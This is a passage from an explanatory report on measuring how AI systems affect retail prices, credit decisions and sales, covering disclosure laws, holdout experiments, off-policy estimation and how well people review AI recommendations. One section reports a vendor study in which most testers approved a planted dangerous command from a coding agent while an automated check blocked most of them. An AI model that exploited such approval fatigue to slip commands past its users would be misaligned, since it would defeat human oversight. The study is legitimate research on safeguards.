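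The coffee at 10.40 needs no notice in New York, because the price is the same for everyone. No notice is required even if the retailer lets recommended prices go live without a manager's approval. The notice therefore discloses a particular use of data, and its absence doesn't mean that a person set the price.

Now suppose the recommender starts using loyalty-card histories. It charges Anna 10.40 and Ben 9.80 for a jar that would have cost them both 10.00 without personal data. They see the same notice and learn from it that an algorithm was involved, which might prompt Anna to compare prices elsewhere. Neither of them learns which purchases affected their price or whether their data raised or lowered it.

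The retailer could measure the effect of using loyalty-card data by running the recommender a second time for each customer without that data and storing both prices. A regulator could then work out who gained and who lost. But the algorithm would also have set the 10.00 price without the data, so measuring the effect of the algorithm itself would require a comparison with no recommender at all. A law that required companies to disclose "the difference AI made" would have to specify which of these effects it meant.

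California gives people more than a notice when its rules cover a decision. The National Law Review reports that consumers may ask how the business processed their personal information and what role the output played in the final decision. A good answer might reveal that a score below 600 leads to automatic refusal. A vague answer, such as "the score informed our assessment", would leave the applicant knowing about as much as Anna learns from New York's notice.

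### Who is able to explain a score

The company that has to explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence, because an outside provider calculated the score. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. The information it did give her suggested that she had very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with an assessment that apparently treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

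In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in the case (C-203/22) that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her personal data would have changed the result.

That suggestion amounts to a relatively easy counterfactual test. Dun & Bradstreet could enter a higher income or a different address and see what happened to the score. This would show how the woman's data influenced her score, but not how the score influenced the operator, which might have refused her for some other reason. Any evidence of the score's effect on the operator's decision would be in the operator's records.

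Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that it was protecting a trade secret. The Court ruled that this didn't automatically justify a refusal. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An overseer can therefore examine evidence that the customer never gets, and could check whether the explanation matches what the software did. The process can take a long time, though. The Austrian court found the violation in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice explained what the company had to disclose.

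In the SCHUFA case, the Court had already noticed that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. Treating the score as a decision lets the applicant ask the agency directly for an explanation. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, she must instead ask the deployer. For the store card, the deployer is the retailer, which may know little more about the score than she does.

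Colorado tries to ensure that the company that has to explain a decision has the information to do so. Developers must give deployers, the companies that use their software, the information they reasonably need for their notices, and must tell them about updates likely to affect the outputs. After a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The deployer must provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the information needed to answer. Either company can withhold trade secrets if it discloses that it is withholding information.

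Enforcement may be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before any lawsuit. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Even if both companies cooperate fully, each can supply only part of the evidence. The credit agency can explain how the applicant's debts lowered her score, and the retailer can report how its clerks treat low scores. To find out whether she was refused the card because of her score, somebody would also have to estimate what the clerk would have done without the score. None of these laws expressly requires anyone to make that estimate.

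The score's influence on the clerk could still matter in a lawsuit. If the applicant sues for discrimination under Colorado law, the court has to divide fault between the developer and the deployer, which here is the retailer. The developer is liable only to the extent that its system materially influenced the decision, and the two companies can't use a contract to shift liability for their own conduct. The developer would want to prove that the clerk would have refused the card anyway, while the retailer would want to prove that she relied on the score. The records that the law mentions by name, version identifiers and changelogs, wouldn't be enough to show which company is right.

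## Randomised comparisons with and without the AI

The retailer could make that estimate for its store card. The software would hide the credit score from the clerk on a random selection of applications, and an auditor would then compare how often clerks refused applicants with and without the score. The applications without a score would be a holdout. A holdout is a randomly chosen group of applications, customers, shops or days for which a company switches the AI off or replaces it with a simple rule.

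Even a complete decision log can't replace a holdout. Suppose the retailer uses AI to choose personal offers for its loyalty-card customers, and logs every offer and order. The log shows that Anna got a coffee voucher and bought coffee, but not whether she would have bought it anyway. Comparing her with Ben, who got no voucher, doesn't help much, because the system picked Anna partly for her habit of buying coffee. If the retailer chooses at random who gets AI offers, the two groups differ only by chance before the offers go out, and a statistician can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

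### A million loyalty-card customers

The retailer has a million such customers and holds out 100,000 of them for a month. The held-out customers see the ordinary shop promotions but get no AI offers.

| | AI offers | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Average spending | 50.80 | 50.00 |

The estimated effect is 0.80 per customer. Spending varies a lot, because many people buy nothing and a few spend hundreds. If the standard deviation is 100, the standard error of the difference is 100 × √(1/900,000 + 1/100,000), or 0.33, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.45. Across 900,000 customers, the AI added an estimated 720,000 in sales, with a 95% interval of about 130,000 to 1.3 million.

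The marketing team's dashboard instead counts every order in which the customer saw an AI recommendation, which is 60% of orders. If those orders are of average size, the dashboard shows 60% of 45.7 million, or 27.4 million, which is 38 times the holdout's estimate. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the dashboard's is much larger because most of the customers it counts would have spent the money anyway.

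An overseer can check a holdout result with little effort. If a retailer meant to hold out 10% of a million customers at random, chance would seldom move the total more than about 600 away from 100,000, so a holdout of 97,000 suggests that the software dropped some people. The comparison has to include everyone originally assigned to each group, even customers who never opened an offer, because people who open offers tend to be keener shoppers. The company should also record the outcome it will measure and the end date before the test starts. If an AI system has no effect, a team that checks 20 unrelated outcomes still has a 64% chance of finding at least one result that is significant at the 5% level.

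The result is an average, so it can't show how the AI affected any one person. In the store-card test, clerks might refuse 30% of applicants when they see the score and 24% when they don't. That six-point difference could mean that seeing the score led clerks to refuse eight applicants in every hundred whom they would otherwise have accepted, and to accept two whom they would otherwise have refused. An applicant who sues can't learn from the test whether she was one of the eight.

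### "AI-influenced" sales

Published figures for AI's contribution to sales often resemble the dashboard. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* credits AI with driving 20% of sales in a season when online sales reached $1.29 trillion worldwide. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, attributes the money to "personalized recommendations and deeper customer engagement". Its note on methods describes using several factors to extrapolate from data on more than 1.5 billion shoppers to the whole industry. The note doesn't define which sales count as driven by AI or mention a comparison group.

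For the week around Black Friday, Salesforce used the looser word "influenced" for the same 20% share, this time of orders, and said the influence came through product recommendations and conversational customer service. That wording would cover an order from a shopper who scrolled past a recommended scarf and bought the boots she had come for. If AI had caused all $262 billion in sales, online holiday sales without it would have been about $1.03 trillion. The release contains no evidence for so large a drop. Even a sale that a shop owes to its AI may have been taken from a rival, in which case it adds nothing to the industry's total.

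Salesforce reported that sales grew 6.2% at companies with their own agents and 3.9% at companies without them. But the companies chose whether to deploy agents, and a fast-growing retailer may have more money to spend on new software. A year later, Salesforce reported that brands with shopping agents were growing seven times faster than competitors without them, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). It's hard to believe that agents improved that much in a year, and a change in which companies belonged to each group could produce the same jump.

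Shoppers also choose for themselves whether to use AI. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) reports that customers who use AI spend around 8% more than those who don't. If keen shoppers were the first to try the assistants, this difference would appear even if the assistants had no influence on spending.

Another common rule credits the AI with whatever a customer buys soon after using it. The marketing software company Klaviyo found that one in nine conversations with its customer-service agent led to an order within 24 hours, according to Business News This Week's *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026). Half of the Black Friday conversations were about matters such as products, prices and discounts. Someone who asks whether a coat comes in green is probably already close to buying it, and might have done so without the agent.

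Comparisons of this kind can even give opposite results. Adobe found that visitors who reached American shopping sites through AI services on Cyber Monday 2026 were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. For the five days before, the analytics company Quantum Metric found that AI-referred visitors were less likely to buy, with 3.01% of their visits ending in a purchase against an average of 3.82%, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). The two companies measured different sites on different days, so they could both be right. Adobe grouped all other traffic together, including paid search, social media and email, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Neither result shows what the AI-referred visitors would have bought if they had found the shop another way.

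### Checking ordinary estimates against experiments

Analysts usually try to fix such comparisons by adjusting for differences between the groups, such as age and past purchases. The best test of whether this works comes from advertising, where platforms have run many experiments whose results researchers can compare with the adjusted estimates.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested methods of adjustment against 15 advertising experiments at Facebook. In half of the experiments, every method got the increase in purchases wrong by a factor of about three. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) repeated the test with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the experiments, but the two methods of adjustment gave 24% and 64%. Facebook's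 software shows ads to people it predicts will respond, and even 5,000 facts weren't enough to correct for that selection. A retailer's recommender also favours products that the customer seems likely to buy, and the retailer knows much less about each customer.

eBay found an even larger gap in its search advertising, where software placed bids automatically. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) describe the tests in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name on two search engines, 99.5% of the lost clicks arrived anyway through the free results. For other searches, eBay switched off its Google ads in a random 30% or so of American media regions. The ads turned out to have raised sales by about 0.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from nothing. That put the return on the advertising money at −63%, with a 95%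 interval from −124% to −3%. A simple comparison of advertising and sales had suggested a return of more than 4,000%, and controls for region and season only brought it down to about 1,600%.

The ads brought in new and occasional customers, but most of the clicks came from frequent buyers, who would have come anyway. A log of clicks and purchases would have shown the same behaviour from both groups.

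### How many customers a test needs

For two equal groups, the number of customers in each is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of spending, and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If average spending is 50 and the standard deviation is 100, the retailer needs 2 × 2.80² × 100² / 0.50², or about 627,000 customers in each group, to detect a 1% change. Detecting a 0.5% change takes four times as many customers because δ is squared.

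The retailer's test was therefore rather small. With 100,000 customers held out, it had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.80, and only a one-in-three chance of detecting 0.50. Splitting the million customers equally would have cut the standard error from 0.33 to 0.20, but it would have cost about 400,000 in lost sales instead of 80,000. Adjusting each customer's spending for what she spent before the test is a cheaper way to improve it. If past and present spending have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the number of customers needed.

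Even very large tests can be inconclusive. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments that a large cross-border online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. One compared marketing messages written by staff with a programme that included AI-written ones, using data on 13.7 million consumers from a single day. Sales were 1.6% higher in the AI group, but the 95% interval ran from roughly −5% to +8%. Hardly anyone buys something because of a phone notification, so average spending was about three cents, with a standard deviation of $1.51. By the formula above, reliably detecting a 1.6% effect would take about 220 million consumers in each group.

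The same experiment did find a significant rise of 3% in the share of people who bought anything, since a yes-or-no outcome is less noisy than the amount spent. Only about 40% of the AI group received AI-written messages, which also diluted the measured effect. A board that heard only "no significant effect on sales" could easily conclude that the messages did nothing, when the data are also consistent with a gain of 8%. The report to the board should include the interval whatever the result.

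### Prices and stock that customers share

For the coffee price, the retailer can randomise whole shops but not individual customers, because everyone in a shop sees the same shelf label. It might sort its 200 shops into pairs with similar past sales and toss a coin to decide which shop in each pair uses the recommender.

Randomising whole shops makes the test less precise, because customers of the same shop have things in common, such as the weather and a rival across the road. If each shop has 5,000 customers and the correlation between their spending is only 0.001, the test needs about six times as many customers as one that randomises individuals. Adding customers to the same shops soon stops helping, so the retailer needs more shops. If people drive between nearby shops to find the lower price, the retailer should randomise larger areas, as eBay did, though it will then have fewer units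 to compare.

A company with a single market, such as a delivery service in one city, can use a switchback test. The company divides time into periods, randomly turns the AI on or off for each one, and compares the periods. At any given moment, every customer and driver in the city is under the same system.

The weakness of a switchback is that one period affects the next. Suppose the recommender cuts the coffee price on the days it is switched on. A shop that normally sells 140 jars a day sells 10 more because of the discount, and another 30 to customers who would otherwise have bought them the next day.

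| | AI off the day before | AI on the day before |
|---|---|---|
| AI on today | 180 jars | 150 jars |
| AI off today | 140 jars | 110 jars |

If the retailer randomises each day separately, the "on" days average 165 jars and the "off" days 125, so the AI seems to add 40 jars a day. But the shop would sell 150 jars a day with the AI always on and 140 with it always off, an increase of only 10. The retailer can get the right answer by using week-long periods and ignoring the first day of each. This assumes that customers stockpile for only one day. Coffee keeps for months, so a cautious retailer would use longer periods and accept having fewer of them.

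### Without the AI, with what instead?

A holdout compares the AI with whatever the company used in its place, and the measured effect can depend heavily on that alternative. Fang and colleagues found their largest effect, a 16.3% rise in sales, in an experiment with 44,614 consumers who asked questions before buying. The control group was unusual, though, because consumers without the AI chatbot received an automatic message that no customer service was available, which was the company's normal practice. Further experiments used other baselines.

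| With AI | Without AI | Difference in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | Message that no service is available | +16.3% |
| Chatbot, with human staff as backup | Message that no service is available | +25% |
| Chatbot, with human staff as backup | Human staff alone | +11.5%, on weaker evidence |

The chatbot alone did about as well as human staff alone. An overseer can use the first row to judge whether the company should have a chatbot or nothing, but needs a comparison with human staff to see what changed when a chatbot replaced them.

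In the other experiments, AI that interpreted search queries raised sales by 2.9%, AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%, and AI-written titles for Google ads had no significant effect. Managers had picked the seven uses partly because they looked promising, so the results don't represent AI in retail generally. One of the researchers worked for the company and two were consultants to it. Still, they reported that two of the uses had no significant effect on sales, and product returns didn't rise in the experiments where the researchers could measure them.

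The baseline matters just as much when an AI sets prices. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports experiments at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charged new business customers $99 a month. The site first offered nearly 8,000 new customers one of ten random prices between $19 and $399. Dubé and Misra used the responses to train a model that set a price for each customer, then tested its prices on another group of new customers. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 86% compared with charging everyone $99. But a better single price would have raised it by 55%, and personalisation raised profit by a further 19% over that better price. A supplier of pricing software would naturally quote the 86%, although much of that gain came from discovering that $99 was too low.

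Companies also have to decide whether "with the AI" means that people had the system or that they used it. Between January and February 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new customer-service workers to receive an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The workers could send the text, edit it or ignore it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that access to the assistant shortened the time to identify the problem by 8.2% and whole chats by 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days hardly changed.

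Those effects are averages over everyone with access, and workers used the suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. Comparing the chats where they used them with the rest would be misleading, because workers with lower past ratings used them more. The standard solution is to divide the effect of access by the rate of use. That rate was 28.7% when averaged over workers and days, so the estimated effect of going from never using the suggestions to always using them is roughly 0.15 rating points.

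That division assumes that a suggestion has no effect unless the worker sends it, edited or not. The assumption can fail because a recommendation can influence someone who rejects it, like the pricing manager who saw 10.40 and charged 10.20. Ni and colleagues found no significant effects on workers who never used the assistant, which is reassuring, but those workers may also never have read its suggestions. The effect of access is a safer measure for an overseer because it doesn't need this assumption. In the retailer's shops, it would cover everything the manager does with a recommendation, including overriding it.

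The average also obscured a decline among the fifth of workers with the best past ratings. The assistant lowered their ratings and increased the number of their customers who got in touch again. These workers were handling several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have distracted them from the chat they were answering.

A holdout also doesn't measure the effect of any AI that the company leaves on. If the retailer turns off the recommender in some shops but keeps using the forecaster to order stock for all of them, the forecaster's effect on empty shelves is the same in both groups. To separate the two systems' effects, the retailer needs a third group of shops, where the recommender runs on last year's sales. An auditor could then compare profits in those shops with profits in the shops that use the forecast, and find the 165 that the forecaster added in the coffee example.

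### Estimating another policy from logged probabilities

If the existing system makes some of its choices at random and logs the probability of each, an overseer can use the log to estimate what would have happened under a system that nobody ran.

Suppose software gives a voucher to each regular customer with probability 0.9 and to each new customer with probability 0.2. There are 1,000 customers of each kind, and the spending figures exclude the value of the voucher.

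| | Got a voucher | Average spending | No voucher | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 900 | 82 | 100 | 80 |
| New customers | 200 | 30 | 800 | 26 |

A dashboard would show that customers with vouchers spent 72.55 on average and the others 32. Most of this gap of about 41 arises because regular customers, who spend more anyway, get most of the vouchers. To correct for this, the auditor weights each customer by 1 divided by the logged probability of the outcome she received, whether that was a voucher or no voucher. The 100 regular customers without a voucher each had a 0.1 chance of not getting one, so each counts ten times and together they represent all 1,000 regular customers. With these weights, average spending would be 56 if everyone got a voucher and 53 if nobody did, so the vouchers add an average of 3 per customer.

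The same log can answer further questions. For any proposed policy, the auditor estimates average spending as

(1/n) × Σ (new probability / logged probability) × spending

where the sum runs over all n customers, and both probabilities refer to what the customer actually received. A policy of giving vouchers only to new customers comes out at 55. The retailer could therefore drop the vouchers for regular customers and lose only 1 in average spending, and the auditor has learned this without a new experiment.

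The method fails completely if the logged probability of the alternative is zero. The retailer's recommender always proposes the price with the highest predicted profit, so it would never have proposed 10.00 for the coffee in the same circumstances. No weighting can then recover what 10.00 would have earned. The retailer could fix this by letting the software choose at random among its listed prices for 5% of decisions.

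Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. A customer who had a 0.001 chance of getting no voucher, and got none, counts a thousand times, so one large order from her can change the estimate greatly. The problem gets worse with each step an agent takes. If a new version of an agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps in a logged conversation, that conversation gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

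The log may also contain the wrong probability, such as the model's confidence that a customer will accept a voucher instead of the probability that the system offers her one. If a later rule withdraws vouchers when the budget runs out, the logged probability will be wrong even if the software recorded it correctly. An auditor can test for these errors by grouping decisions by logged probability and checking how often customers received vouchers. About a fifth of customers with a logged probability of 0.2 should have received one.

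### Where experiments mislead

A holdout comparison is reliable only if treating one customer doesn't affect another. If AI offers persuade 900,000 people to buy coffee and the shops run out, held-out customers can't buy any, and the AI appears to have raised sales when it only changed who got the coffee. Conversely, if a held-out customer uses her sister's voucher, the offers look less effective than they are. Fang and colleagues considered such spillovers and judged them small, since by their estimate the buyers in any one AI group made up less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers. A company that gives the AI to 90% of its customers can't rely on that argument. The shop and region designs help, but they can't show what happens when every competitor adopts the same software.

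Rare harms barely show up in a test of average spending. Suppose the customer-service agent gives dangerous advice about an allergy to 3 customers in 100,000, and human staff would give it to 1. A test with 900,000 customers served by the AI and 100,000 served by human staff would produce, on average, 27 cases in the first group and 1 in the second. Even if the AI made no difference, the smaller group would have at most 1 of the 28 cases about a fifth of the time by chance. The test therefore couldn't confirm that the AI had tripled the risk, and an auditor would have to read the 28 conversations.

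Detecting slow effects depends more on a test's length than on its size. The fashion platform whose sales fell months after its AI had raised margins would have passed a three-week test, because customers take time to notice that prices have gone up or that complaints are not resolved. A retailer can keep a small holdout for a year or longer, which also preserves a record of sales at prices set without the AI, in case managers forget what they used to charge. However, long holdouts become less reliable as people open new accounts, share loyalty cards or move to a town where the AI is on.

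A retailer that uses an advertising platform to compare an AI-written ad with one by its own staff can get a misleading result, because the platform's software may show each ad to the people most likely to respond to it. Braun and Schwartz (2025) call this divergent delivery in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*. Suppose that 3% of coffee lovers and 1% of everyone else click on either ad, so the ads are equally good. If coffee lovers make up 70% of the audience for the AI's ad and 30% for the other, the click rates are 2.4% and 1.6%, and the AI's ad looks 50% better. The retailer can still learn which ad does better on that platform with that delivery system, but not which one people find more persuasive. A test that keeps a random group of users from seeing any of the retailer's ads, as in the Facebook experiments, avoids this problem because both groups are random.

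The experiment with Google ad titles had a related complication. Fang and colleagues randomised by product, so the products were comparable, but the AI-written titles got fewer views as well as fewer clicks. They suggest Google's software may have ranked the AI's titles lower, so the result may reflect Google's auction more than shoppers' responses to the titles.

Randomised comparisons can also disadvantage the people assigned to the worse option. Missing a coffee voucher for a month is a small loss, and before the test nobody knows whether the vouchers are worth having. Charging two customers different prices for the same jar is harder to defend, even for a few weeks, and the grocery delivery company Instacart ended its price tests in December 2025 after outsiders exposed them. Randomly refusing credit to people who would otherwise get it would be worse still. Hiding the score from the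 clerk is less harsh, because every applicant still gets a decision based on her payslips, although some may borrow more than they can repay. The retailer could limit that risk by hiding the score only for small credit limits, but it would then learn nothing about how the score influences large ones.

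## Studies of people who review and override AI recommendations

The retailer can measure the credit score's average effect on refusals by hiding it from some clerks, but this doesn't measure what the clerks contribute when they see it. Similarly, an overseer may want to know how much the manager contributed to the decision to charge 10.40 for the coffee.

Companies often measure the AI's influence by its acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people approve unchanged. Suppose a retailer has two pricing managers, Maria and Tom, who each review 300 recommended prices a day and accept 95% of them. Maria nearly always arrives at the recommended price by herself. Tom clicks through the list and changes the prices of a few products whose names catch his eye. Both logs contain 285 acceptances and 15 overrides a day. The time stamps don't help much to distinguish the two managers, because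 Maria is experienced and works as fast as Tom.

Counting overrides doesn't show how well someone reviews recommendations either. Suppose 15 of the day's 300 recommended prices are bad, and Maria and Tom each override 15. If Maria overrides exactly the bad ones, she is a perfect reviewer, whereas if Tom chooses at random, he catches fewer than one bad price on average and changes about 14 good ones.

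Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too much on automated advice. Tom may well have this bias, but his acceptance rate isn't evidence of it, since accepting good advice is not a bias. People can also rely too much on the absence of a warning. A manager who trusts the software to warn her about large price rises may not notice a 4% rise when the warning limit is 5%.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

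The retailer can tell Maria and Tom apart by picking ten products a day at random for each of them and hiding the recommendation until the manager has entered a price. After 20 working days, it will have 200 blind decisions from each.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommended price when she or he can see it | 95% | 95% |
| Chooses the same price when it is hidden | 90% | 30% |
| Difference | 5 points | 65 points |

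The recommender moves about 5% of Maria's prices to the recommended figure and about 65% of Tom's. These figures come from a small holdout test of each manager, which takes them perhaps ten minutes a day. The test would also be better evidence of real human involvement, which matters under some laws, than a signature on every price.

After the manager enters her own price, the software can show her the recommendation and let her revise the price. That adds a record of what changed her mind, but people who have just committed to a figure may defend it. The retailer should therefore measure influence by comparing the prices she entered blind with the prices of ordinary products, where she saw the recommendation first.

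Blind samples have other weaknesses. Tom may think harder about ten products than he would about 300. The forecast is probably still on his screen, so the sample doesn't measure its influence on him. And if Maria learned the trade from two years of recommended prices, some of her seemingly independent agreement comes from the recommender's earlier influence.

Agreement also doesn't show that Maria is still checking the recommended prices. She may have noticed that the recommender is nearly always right and stopped reading the list. Her blind prices would still match the recommendations, but she would miss a nonsensical price caused by a software fault.

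### Planted errors

An auditor can test attention by occasionally replacing a recommendation with a wrong one and recording whether the reviewer stops it. The software has to withdraw the planted price before it reaches a shelf, and the managers should know that these tests happen, but not when. One planted error a day gives Maria about 20 tests a month. If she catches 15, her catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The results also depend on which errors are planted, because almost anyone who looks will stop coffee at 104.00, while a price of 10.90 tests judgment more than attention.

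The largest recent test of this kind involved Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which used to ask users to approve each action by default. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

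Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have approved requests quickly from the start.

The 13.6% probably understates how well people protect their own work, because the testers were in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result to justify making the automated check its default. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Even with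 generous allowance for these limitations, a person who approves a long series of requests looks like a weak safeguard.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are presumably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. Plans may be worse than commands or leave more room for taste. Still, the difference suggests that the retailer might get more useful review from Tom by asking him to approve next week's pricing plan than by showing him 300 prices.

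### A number for the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to what a joint system of human and machine does. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. The measure is

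responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that takes effect, and Y is everything the AI measured, concluded and recommended. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the AI's output. The person's responsibility is 0 if the output completely determines the action, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help predict the action.

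Take the store card, with a score that recommends refusal for half the applicants. The clerk follows the recommendation 95% of the time, whichever way it points, so she grants half the applications and refuses half. The total uncertainty is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.29 bits

so her responsibility is about 0.29.

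| How often the clerk follows the recommendation | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The 0.29 is a share of the uncertainty, so it doesn't mean that she decided 29% of the cases. Entropy rises steeply as soon as an outcome stops being certain.

An auditor can calculate the measure from an ordinary decision log. This is convenient, but it is also the main limitation, because two clerks with identical logs get identical scores even if one agrees with the recommendations and the other never reads the applications. The measure counts only the part of a person's decisions that the AI's output doesn't predict, so someone who independently reaches the same answers as the AI gets no credit. A clerk who ignored the AI's output and tossed a coin would get the maximum score of 1, and one who always did the opposite of the recommendation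 would get 0.

The result also depends on how the auditor codes the actions. Suppose the auditor codes each coffee price as "approved" or "changed" and treats the recommender as always proposing "approve". The AI's output is then constant and can't predict what the manager does, so the manager's responsibility comes out as 1 even if the manager approves 97% of prices. To avoid this, the auditor has to use the prices themselves.

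Douer and Meyer developed the measure for design decisions, and their main example is a weapon system that classifies possible targets while an operator decides whether to engage. They assume an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is, has some independent information and combines it perfectly with the machine's output. The operator's responsibility falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. So a person can contribute almost nothing without being lazy or biased, because deferring to the machine is sensible. But a rational operator relies less on the machine, even when it is better than the operator, if the operator and the machine's designers put very different values on mistakes.

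Their model also gives the same responsibility to an operator who must authorise each engagement and one whose silence lets it go ahead, as long as both have time to decide. In both arrangements the operator has the final say, and can even engage an object that the machine has rejected. The researchers conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can mislead, because the person may be blamed for outcomes she hardly influenced. The model assumes that people and machines don't change over time, so an auditor should recalculate the responsibility figure after each update and as staff gain experience.

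### Forecast value added

Responsibility and influence don't show whether the person improved the decision. Forecasting is one of the few areas where companies can check this routinely. They can use forecast value added, which measures how much each step of a forecasting process reduces error compared with the step before. The retailer could calculate it by keeping three forecasts for every product: a simple one that repeats last week's sales, the AI's forecast, and the forecast after a planner has adjusted it.

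| Forecast | Average error | Value added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 30% | |
| AI forecaster | 22% | 8 points |
| After the planner's adjustments | 24% | −2 points |

The whole process beats the simple rule by 6 points, but it would do better without the planner. If she adjusted only a quarter of the products, each adjustment added an average of 8 points of error.

The method works because the error of all three forecasts can be measured against actual sales, including the two the retailer didn't use. It fails when the forecast affects sales. If the planner cuts the coffee forecast from 1,000 jars to 900, the shops stock 900 and sell out. Her forecast then has no error and the AI's looks 11% too high, although customers may have wanted 1,000.

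*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts collected from four companies. At three of them, people's adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

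*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers, where staff adjusted between 61% and 92% of the monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer, where staff adjusted 8% of the weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table shows the median error for the forecasts that people changed. The simple rule uses the previous period's sales as the forecast.

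| | Simple rule | Software | After adjustment | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 25.8% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 25.2% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 14.7% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, they doubled its error. When they lowered one, they made it more accurate than the software's, but the simple rule would have been more accurate than either. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the mean error from 29% to 40%, because a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements. An overseer who asked only for "the average effect" could be told that raising forecasts helped or that it hurt, depending on whether the median or the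 mean was reported.

Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism, since people tend to expect too much from a promotion. Lowered forecasts may also have done better partly because shops stocked less and sold out. The software used simple statistical methods on data from 2003 to 2005, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a planner would add to a modern AI forecaster. The pattern has held up better. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pools about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and finds that upward adjustments were again more likely than downward ones to make forecasts worse, and that large cuts were particularly helpful. Overall, adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products.

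### Overriding the answer or correcting the input

A more accurate forecast doesn't always increase profit, because running out of a part may cost far more than storing a spare one. Two field experiments in the car parts trade measured profit directly and had opposite results.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement parts whose merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on such products, so one would expect merchants to know more about them than the tool can learn from that data.

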